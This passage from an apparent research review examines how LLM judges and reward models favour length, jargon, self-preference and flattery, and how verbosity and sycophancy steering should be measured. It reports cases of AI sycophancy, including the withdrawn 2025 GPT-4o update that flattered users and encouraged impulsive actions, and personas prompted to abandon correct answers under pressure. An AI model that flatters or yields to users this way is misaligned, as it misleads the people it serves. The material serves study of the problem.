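None of the five features is confident tone. Vagueness isn't its opposite either, since a vague answer can sound completely sure of itself.

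### How training data may produce the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the human preference data used to train the four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained to predict these choices could easily learn to reward list formatting or jargon.

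This explanation is less complete for length and sycophancy. Each trait's correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the study's own ratings. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify faint patterns in the data. They also found that retraining on counterexamples, which a later section covers, reduced the skew. This shows that data can change the bias, but not that the original data caused it. The analysis also does not cover the prompted judges, which had the largest sycophancy skew and whose developers used different training data.

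### When a feature overturns a correct verdict

The two versions in a counterfactual pair are supposed to be equally good. JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, instead tests whether a feature can make a judge choose a worse response. It covers twelve biases, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy.

Zhou and colleagues started with 500 pairs for each bias, taken from a dataset in which people had marked the better response. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove the feature from the better response and add it to the worse one. For biases other than length, they used only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one, so that length would not distort the results.

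Some rewrites improved the worse response. In one pair, the user said "I want to argue with you", and a rewrite meant only to add attractive formatting produced a useful guide to debating. To remove such cases, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten responses and kept a pair only if it still chose the one that people had preferred. This left 291 pairs for length, 351 for assertiveness and 295 for sycophancy.

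The bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}}$$

The table gives this rate for six judges, along with their accuracy on the original pairs across all the biases that apply to them. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Length | Assertiveness | Sycophancy |
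|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1 | 38.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1 | 51.2 | 68.4 | 45.4 |

Skywork and RB2 are reward models, while Prometheus is a language model fine-tuned for judging. All the judges except Prometheus have almost the same accuracy, but their rates for length range from 11.2% to 38.2%, so judges with similar accuracy can differ in bias. Length was the most effective of the three features against every judge except Prometheus, which was most sensitive to assertiveness.

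Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude's rate for length is based on about 258 correct verdicts, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 16%.

The rate also leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases, 384 of Claude's verdicts became wrong and 291 became right, a net loss of 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 became wrong and 118 became right. Much of Claude's apparent sensitivity may come from close calls that any rewrite could have changed, but this can't explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

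The rate can also understate the problem, because a bias may shift a score without changing the verdict. For the RB2 model, the average score gap between the better and the worse response fell from 1.44 to 0.92 after the rewriting. Steering studies usually compare average scores, so shifts like this would affect their results even if no verdict changed.

### Problems with the rewrites and the human votes

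Lengthening an answer always changes something else about it. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version specifies at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and uses far more technical language. A judge that prefers it may be responding to the extra information or the jargon rather than the length. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set of GPT-4 rewrites meant to add formatting or references, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

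Filtering the rewrites helps, but JudgeBiasBench uses another judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the filter. If Gemini favours long answers, it will sometimes choose the worse response because of its added length, and the researchers will discard that pair. The benchmark would then lose some of the pairs in which length has the strongest effect and understate the bias of other judges that share this preference.

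Two PhD students checked 100 of the pairs that passed the filter. They found that the rewrite had added the intended feature in 95% and preserved the order of quality in 97%. Only 16 of the pairs were for sycophancy, and in three of those the rewrite had failed to add it. Because the students checked only pairs that had passed, they couldn't tell which pairs the filter had wrongly removed.

The human votes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are another weak point because the sample is small. Without ties and evenly split votes, 89 pairs remained for length and 85 for sycophancy. The human skew of 33.7% for length therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points. The true value could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, but it is very probably below the reward models' 60.1%.

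The majority vote on any single pair is much less certain. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement rates of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people who chose between the two versions by tossing a coin would be unanimous a quarter of the time, giving an agreement rate of 75%. The comparison is inexact because raters could also declare a tie, but they clearly agreed very little.

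This makes miscalibration hard to interpret for these two traits. The reward models' miscalibration for sycophancy was 40.6%, but any judge would disagree with about half of the human votes if those votes were random. Skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs and doesn't require each vote to be right. Random votes would also pull the human skew toward 50%, so people's real preference for the longer versions may be even lower than the measured 33.7%.

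### When the estimate of a bias is itself confounded

Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, shows that what is measured as bias can turn out to be something else. Several earlier studies paired the judge's wrong answers with better answers to the same questions from another model, and counted the judge's votes for its own answers as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that can't answer a question may also be unable to grade answers to it. Such a judge would often vote for a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the better answer the same. Only the extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer, compared with the other model's, counts as self-preference.

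On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6%. It gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher probability, so its self-preference after the correction was −5.1 points. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 54.1% and still had a self-preference of 20 points after the correction. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

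The correction also changed which judges looked most biased. On a coding benchmark, Qwen2.5 72B went from the third-lowest self-preference to the highest. A researcher choosing a judge from the original figures might have picked the one with the strongest self-preference.

The control is imperfect because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. For the more subjective tasks, Roytburg and colleagues also used other language models to decide which answer was better. Restricting the control to models with comparable overall ability, or to answers with the same mistake, gave similar results.

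The same problem can affect estimates of length bias. A judge with only a weak preference between two answers may change its verdict after any rewrite, and a test that only makes answers longer will count that change as an effect of length. A paraphrase of the same length as the original would be a useful control. If the judge changed its verdict almost as often after the paraphrase as after the longer rewrite, length would explain very little.

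### Newer judges may have the opposite bias

Most of the judges in the rewriting experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and their biases may not carry over to current models. A test may also detect bias in only one direction. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested for verbosity bias by padding the worse of two answers and recording how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. A judge that dislikes padding passes this test easily, because the padding gives it another reason to reject the worse answer.

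Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also padded the better answer. To allow for chance, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between the two runs from the share that changed after rewriting. They called a judge biased only if the difference was clearly above 5%.

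Padding the worse answer biased one of the two judges from 2024, and padding the better answer biased neither. All five judges from 2026 were biased by padding in the better answer, but none by padding in the worse one. These newer judges apparently penalise padding, even though they were instructed to ignore length.

Some of the changed verdicts may be justified. Both answers in each pair were correct and complete, and one was better because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding could have removed that advantage.

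Correcting for bias with an estimate from an older judge could make the result less accurate. Suppose a researcher steers a model toward verbosity, with *m* = 0.5 and *x* = 1 in the illustrative model. The older judge had *b* = 0.3, but the new one has *b* = −0.1, so the measured gain is 0.4. Subtracting the old bias would reduce the estimate to 0.1, which is much further from the true effect of 0.5 than the uncorrected gain.

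## Verbosity: length, filler and completeness

An answer can be verbose because it has more words, more filler or more information, and these don't always increase together. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris. I hope that helps!" adds filler, while "Paris, which is also the country's largest city" adds information. Steering toward verbosity could produce either, and most users would value them differently.

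In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) estimated what chatbot responses consist of. Two of the researchers labelled 500 responses that ten models gave to factual questions. The minimal answer took up about 42% of the text. Additional helpful information made up 21% and explanations 11.5%, while 18% was irrelevant to the question and 5.2% was conversational, such as an offer of further help. The small remainder repeated earlier parts of the response. These labels are partly a matter of opinion, and the two researchers disagreed most about what was redundant.

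### Counting words

Length is the easiest of the three traits to check, because a word count doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* uses fixed rules like this for every attribute it measures, so that no one mistakes a judge's error for a steering failure.

Its researchers asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them slightly longer and much less formal. They placed each text on scales from 0 to 1 for length, formality, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary, and then split the steering error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error in the direction the user asked for, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the size of the change in directions the user didn't ask for, divided by the size of the whole change. Suppose a user wants length to rise by 0.4, and the model raises length by 0.3 and formality by 0.3:

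$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.71$$

Among the models tested without repeated sampling, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality across all requests, at 0.718, which is still high. A judge that prefers a lengthened text may therefore be responding to its formality.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, used activation vectors to steer the length of step-by-step answers in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built the vectors from verbose and terse answers to the same prompts and measured length by counting tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median answer grew steadily from 203 to 258 tokens as steering strength increased. At higher strengths, answers ran on toward the 2,048-token limit, and eventually none of them ended properly. Steering toward terseness shortened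 answers by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, and stronger steering produced empty output.

In a plain average of token counts, endless repetition would have looked like successful steering toward verbosity. Bhandari and Wade therefore excluded answers that looped or hit the length limit, and reported how often this happened. Readers need both the average length and the exclusion rate, because the excluded answers can be the longest. The token counts are also rough, since there were only about ten prompts at each steering strength.

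Answers are probably hard to shorten because of the method more than the models. Poddar and colleagues cut response length by up to 88% with a prompt that asked for only the minimal answer. But when they fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on human-written answers, its responses became about 25% longer relative to the reference answers. A simple count was enough to show that the steering had lengthened responses instead of shortening them.

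Researchers should measure response length even when they are steering toward a trait other than verbosity. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making a model more compassionate also lengthened its responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high steering strengths, while two other methods did not have this effect.

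A word count doesn't measure how much information an answer contains. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", and the chatbots gave much poorer answers. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and checked which of them survived in the restricted one. On average, only 49.8% did. When the restriction was on bullet points and lists, the answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims.

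### Five judges and the same padded answers

Soumik tested whether judges prefer a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that elaborated on it without new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and its signed score was

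$$P(\text{prefers longer}) - P(\text{prefers shorter})$$

Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut off at about 182 words. In these truncation pairs, the longer answer really is better.

The table gives results for three ways of prompting the judge. The judge gives a verdict with reasons under the basic prompt, and must first analyse the pair step by step under the reasoning prompt. The combined prompt adds a scoring rubric, and the judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

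| Judge | Expansion, basic prompt | Expansion, reasoning prompt | Expansion, combined prompt | Chose complete answer, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

One of the paper's four main claims is that judges generally prefer conciseness, with negative scores on the expansion pairs for every model. But in the paper's own table, three of the five scores are positive even with the basic prompt. The claim is probably left over from an earlier version of the analysis, which confused the longer answer with the answer in a particular position. The abstract describes the results correctly.

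With 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.28. Claude's −0.12 and GPT-4o's −0.04 are therefore consistent with no preference, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be explained by chance. The pairs are also flawed because the "expansion" was shorter than the original in 16 of them, so a judge that chose the longer answer in those pairs was choosing the one without the elaboration.

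These differences can reverse the conclusion of a steering study that uses preference scores. If a tie counts as half a win, a score of +0.44 means that the longer version wins 72% of the time, and −0.12 means that it wins 44%. If a vector lengthened a model's answers in the same way as these expansions, a researcher who used Llama as the judge would report a clear improvement, while one who used Claude would conclude that steering had made the answers slightly worse. A vector that shortened answers in the reverse way would have a win rate of 28% with Llama and 56% with Claude.

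Even the judge's prompt could change the conclusion. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer version's win rate rose from 48% with the basic prompt to 64% with the combined one. The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a standard set of comparisons, from 58% to 69.5%. A researcher would have good reason to adopt it, but might not notice that it also changed Claude's mild preference for shorter answers into a mild preference for longer ones.

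The near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues reported for judges from 2026 are weak evidence that those judges are safe to use. The correlations were just as low for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.0025) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.0011), the two judges that most favoured the longer answers in Soumik's test. A steered and an unsteered answer from the same model are more like Soumik's pairs than like the ordinary pairs behind those correlations. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising beyond the single judging prompt they used.

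Reward models also differ in whether they favour or penalise length. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on school mathematics problems, comparing an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, and then used a language model to lengthen the correct solution to about 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the original pairs, but usually chose the correct solution once it was longer. Several newer models became less likely to choose the correct solution when it was lengthened, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

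### Are longer answers better because they are more complete?

Judges may be right to prefer longer answers, since these usually contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) supports a version of this argument. It divides the quality a judge perceives into desirability, which covers things like consistency and toxicity and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the response. On this account, longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass. The paper measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question. This isn't quite the same as usefulness, because an irrelevant digression is also hard to predict.

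Every judge preferred the complete answer in at least 22 of Soumik's 25 truncation pairs, which seems to support the argument, but a judge that only counted words would have got all 25 right. Truncation may also leave an abrupt ending, which a judge could notice without weighing the missing content.

The expansion pairs are a better test because the extra words are supposed to add no facts. A judge that values length only for the information it adds should be indifferent to the expanded version or prefer the shorter one. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o and Claude fit this description, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly don't. Completeness may well explain why Llama and Gemini prefer the longer of two ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain why they prefer the expanded versions. The elaboration may have made some of the 64-word answers easier to follow, in which case part of the preference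 is justified. Length control, a statistical adjustment covered in a later section, would remove that part too.

A preference for more informative answers can mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that assess answers about images. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time overall. When that share was raised to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Steering that adds plausible but false detail could therefore score well with a judge that favours completeness.

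### Testing verbosity steering

A study of verbosity steering should report word counts for steering in both directions, along with the share of responses that are empty, repetitive or unfinished. It should also measure information separately. One option is to reverse the check that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used, by listing the claims in the steered answer and counting how many are missing from the unsteered one. If steering takes an answer from 200 words and 10 claims to 400 words and 11 claims, it has mostly added filler. If the longer answer has 19 claims, steering has added detail, though someone still has to check that the claims are true and relevant. A language model would probably do the listing and checking, so this method still relies on a judge, although deciding whether a text contains a particular claim is a much narrower task than deciding whether the text is good.

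*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) measures filler by having a language model shorten the answer in three separate ways: summarising it in new words, summarising it by extracting parts of the original, and deleting as many words as possible while keeping the meaning. The score is the average of the three results. Deletion is probably the most informative, since a summary drops useful detail as well as filler.

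General quality ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' study, the restrictions appeared to lower quality by only 3.5% when a judge scored each answer on its own, but the drop was 23% when the same judge compared the answers side by side. Pointwise scoring might therefore miss most of the harm done by steering toward brevity. In the same study, ten people rated information and surface qualities separately. Ratings for information, such as coverage and correctness, fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those for verbosity and readability, a difference that a single overall rating would not have shown.

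Comparing answers with a short reference can introduce the opposite bias, in favour of brevity. Poddar and colleagues found that asking for only the minimal answer improved quality, but they measured quality with ROUGE-L F1. This metric combines recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the response in the same order, with precision, the share of the response's words that match the reference. If a four-word reference appears in full in a 40-word response, recall is 1, precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. Cutting the response to eight words raises F1 to 0.67, although it contains the same four words. Reporting recall alongside F1 would have been safer.

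Another useful test is to steer toward verbosity when the user has explicitly asked for a short answer. The fit score should then fall. If it rises, the judge's bias toward length outweighs the user's request (*b* > *m* in the illustrative model).

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, provide 304 prompts that could serve as a starting point. They call for brevity by their nature, so a researcher would still have to add the explicit request. Each prompt comes with a minimal sufficient answer, such as "George Orwell" for "Who wrote 1984?", and the score is the number of characters beyond it:

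$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{response length} - \text{minimal length})$$

Without the minimal answer, the count would treat necessary and unnecessary words alike. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released years before most of the 76 models tested, had the lowest average excess at about 23 characters, compared with about 87 for GPT-5.2. But the excess can't go below zero, so an empty response gets a perfect score. Bhandari and Wade got empty responses when steering toward brevity, so a test of such steering also has to check that the response contains the answer.

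## Flattery: praise, agreement and approval

Suppose a user shares a poem and says that rhyme is old-fashioned and that Shakespeare never used it. A chatbot could praise the poem, agree about rhyme, or accept the false claim about Shakespeare. Researchers call all of this sycophancy, but each kind needs its own test. Anyone can look up whether Shakespeare rhymed. A researcher can test the agreement about rhyme by having another user say the opposite and seeing whether the chatbot agrees with that too. Praise is the hardest to test, because there is no correct answer to how good a poem is.

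A response can flatter the user while disagreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's statement but affirms the user, which they call social sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that a test of agreement with factual claims and a test of social sycophancy ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on the first test and the least on the second.

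In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar split within one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They used system prompts to give it three personas. The objective persona had to put accuracy before agreement, the soft-sycophantic one had to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic one had to agree even when that made it less accurate. The baseline had no persona prompt. All figures are percentages.

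| Persona | More positive feedback after "I really like" | Took both sides of a conflict | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 65.2 | 19.4 | 81.9 |
| Baseline | 94.7 | 24.6 | 59.6 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 91.6 | 40.7 | 44.7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 90.4 | 62.7 | 8.7 |

For the feedback column, GPT-4o compared the model's comments on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without the user's remark that they liked it. The column excludes ties. The next column shows how often the model told both people in a dispute that they were not in the wrong, across 1,591 disputes described once from each side. The last column shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, after a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer.

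Compared with the baseline, the hard-sycophantic prompt made the model abandon most of its correct answers but didn't make its feedback any kinder. A researcher who measured only feedback would have concluded that the steering had failed.

People also distinguish kinds of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides people's ratings into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A chatbot designed to be highly sycophantic scored about two standard deviations higher than a less sycophantic one on agreement and obsequiousness, but only about half a standard deviation higher on excitement. A single score for sycophancy doesn't show which of these has changed.

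### How model judges score flattery

Sycophancy scores may also partly measure length. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight Gemini models with 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. The seven categories of prompt include "authority pressure", where the user claims expertise to push a false statement, and "egotistical validation", where the user demands praise for their intellect or abilities. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview rated each of the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy.

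Keough then measured the correlation between length and the sycophancy score in a sample of 1,200 responses. It was +0.178 overall, +0.548 for authority pressure and −0.163 for egotistical validation.

A judge that mistakes length for flattery would produce a positive correlation between response length and sycophancy ratings. An unbiased judge could produce one too, because a response that compliments the user before answering is both longer and more flattering than one that only answers. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge is biased.

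Keough argues that the negative correlation for egotistical validation counts against a pure length bias. One user in this category claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model did so and also called the user a visionary. Praise like this can be short, while an honest answer has to explain why the idea is less impressive than the user hopes. The judge must therefore be responding to something besides length. It could still have a length bias, though, because a preference for long responses would only weaken the negative correlation.

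The largest correlations, for authority pressure and for unethical proposals (+0.510), may have another cause. These are also the only two categories in which the judges almost never remarked that the user had asked for nothing harmful. A model can refuse a harmful request in one sentence but needs more text to carry it out, so length in these categories may mostly reflect whether the model complied.

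A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing flattering and plain responses of the same length. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu came close to this in their sycophancy steering experiments by limiting every response to 48 tokens. This leaves little room for length to affect the score, but if a response opens with a compliment and corrects the user later, the judge may see only the compliment.

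Sycophancy scores are also least reliable in the middle of the scale. When Keough had four models rate the same 1,200 responses, the highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 0.14 points for responses with almost no sycophancy and 1.66 points for moderately sycophantic ones. Steering that adds a little flattery would move responses into the range where judges disagree most.

Human ratings were inconclusive. The main judge and a panel of five people largely agreed on whether a response had challenged the user, but their sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.23. The panel was also far from independent, since it consisted of Keough, three family members and one other person.

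Preference scores and fit scores have a different problem, because the judge's instructions may implicitly reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed especially likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

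### Testing both stances

Agreement is sycophantic only if the model would also have agreed with the opposite view. Buchan (2026) tested this in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 25 topics, from cats and dogs to the shape of the Earth. The user stated a view in one conversation and the opposite view in another. Buchan prompted the model to talk like a friend and to answer YES or NO before explaining. A program extracted the answer, so the results didn't depend on a judge's taste.

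When the user said that books are better than films, the model agreed 90% of the time. It disagreed about as often when the user said that films are better, so it apparently had a stable preference for books. A test with only the first stance would have recorded the agreement as sycophancy.

A study can make the same mistake with facts. If a user says that the Earth is round and the model agrees, the user's opinion may not have influenced the answer. A study that counts every agreement as flattery would give this model a worse score than a model that wrongly contradicts the user.

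Buchan measures the degree of sycophancy on a topic by the lower of the two agreement rates:

$$s = \min(a_A, a_B)$$

Here $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the shares of trials in which the model agrees with each stance. For books and films, rates of about 90% and 10% give a score of 10%. A model that agreed with both stances 90% of the time would score 90%. On seven of the 25 topics, including tea and coffee, the model agreed with both stances more than 60% of the time.

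Buchan then steered the model toward disagreement, using a vector built in the usual way from disagreeing and agreeing answers. On the sycophantic topics, agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements started at 96% and fell by 14%, or by 20% in another of the paper's comparisons. The model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round and that the moon landing was real.

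The vector therefore suppressed agreement in general, but it suppressed sycophantic agreement far more. The starting points were nearly equal, so they can't explain the difference.

A test using only one kind of statement could easily have missed the damage. The model agreed with claims such as "the Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time before steering, so a test using only false claims would have shown almost no change. In a test using only opinions, every fall in agreement would have looked like an improvement.

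The damage also depended on the prompt. When Buchan replaced the friendly prompt with a neutral one, the unsteered model agreed with the sycophantic items only 5% of the time, so there was little sycophancy to remove. Yet the same vector, at half the earlier strength, cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%. With the friendly prompt, the loss at that strength was only 3%.

These results come from one small model and one way of building the vector. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, so Buchan couldn't test whether it had the same side effect.

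### People as judges of flattery

Researchers often check a model judge against people, but people can favour flattery too, especially when they are the ones being flattered. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 804 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI response that either affirmed that person's actions or sided with the Reddit users. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

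According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, participants in both experiments rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher. The difference was 0.64 points on a 7-point scale for the imagined disputes and 0.46 for the real ones. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. These effects persisted when the researchers accounted for whether the response sounded warm or machine-like, so a friendly tone alone probably doesn't explain them.

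Participants who received sycophantic responses also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If a researcher used their ratings as preference scores, steering toward sycophancy would look like an improvement.

One limitation is that the participants compared affirmation only with criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral option. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order, and then choose which one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

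How people rate a sycophantic AI depends on which quality they are asked to rate. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic one clearly higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but the two were about equal for practical advice and new perspectives. A study that measures only overall satisfaction would combine these judgments into one score.

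People may also like a response for its manner. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reworded responses to sound more open to the other person's view without changing their conclusion. People rated the new wording on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour it. The ratings were about +1.0 for comments written by humans and between +0.2 and +0.24 for those written by models. The effect may be smaller for models because their original responses already sounded much more receptive. A steering vector that only made a model more courteous could therefore raise approval, and a researcher might attribute the increase to agreement.

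### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This early assessment didn't come from a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

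Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user feedback.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the model's sycophancy and began a full rollback the next day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

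User approval had influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. If users' ratings favour agreeable responses, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and this change then looks like an improvement in an A/B test based on similar ratings.

### When flattery doesn't win approval

Other experiments found no preference for more flattery, or even a preference against it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments, donations and public policy. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one prompted to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Yet people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less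 enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

Naveed and Fain also found no benefit from extra sycophancy. In their experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four personas. On a 5-point scale, the objective persona scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these.

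Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as validating as users want. This would explain why people preferred the sycophantic response when the alternative was criticism, but not when it was an ordinary chatbot's response. If so, approval wouldn't follow the straight line assumed in the illustrative model. Steering a chatbot away from flattery would lower approval, but steering it toward more flattery would raise approval little or not at all, even though the chatbot's behaviour could still change a great deal.

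Flattery can also reduce trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that when a chatbot was already complimentary, adapting its opinions to the user's made it seem less authentic and reduced trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had people answer factual questions using either standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. Those who used the sycophantic version trusted it less, in both their behaviour and their ratings.

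People don't always notice sycophancy, however. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most participants working on a technical problem couldn't tell a more sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one, and gave both high ratings for helpfulness and reliability.

The preference data used to train models is also mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets. The preferred response was more validating more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is justified, because it also appeared when the user's claim was correct.

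The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries to study diverse values. Human approval of flattery therefore seems to depend on who is asked and how.

The raters' personal stake may matter too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, human raters showed no overall preference for sycophantic rewrites, while prompted judges clearly favoured them. But the human raters were judging responses to opinions that weren't their own. A study that validates its judge with such raters may underestimate how much actual users would like the flattery.

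### Checks that need no judge

The simplest check for agreement with a user's opinions is to reverse the user's view and keep everything else the same. In a balanced test with two possible answers, a model that ignores the user's opinion will match it about half the time. On one such test, with questions about language research, Naveed and Fain's objective persona agreed with the user 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 89.5%. A program can count these answers without rating their quality.

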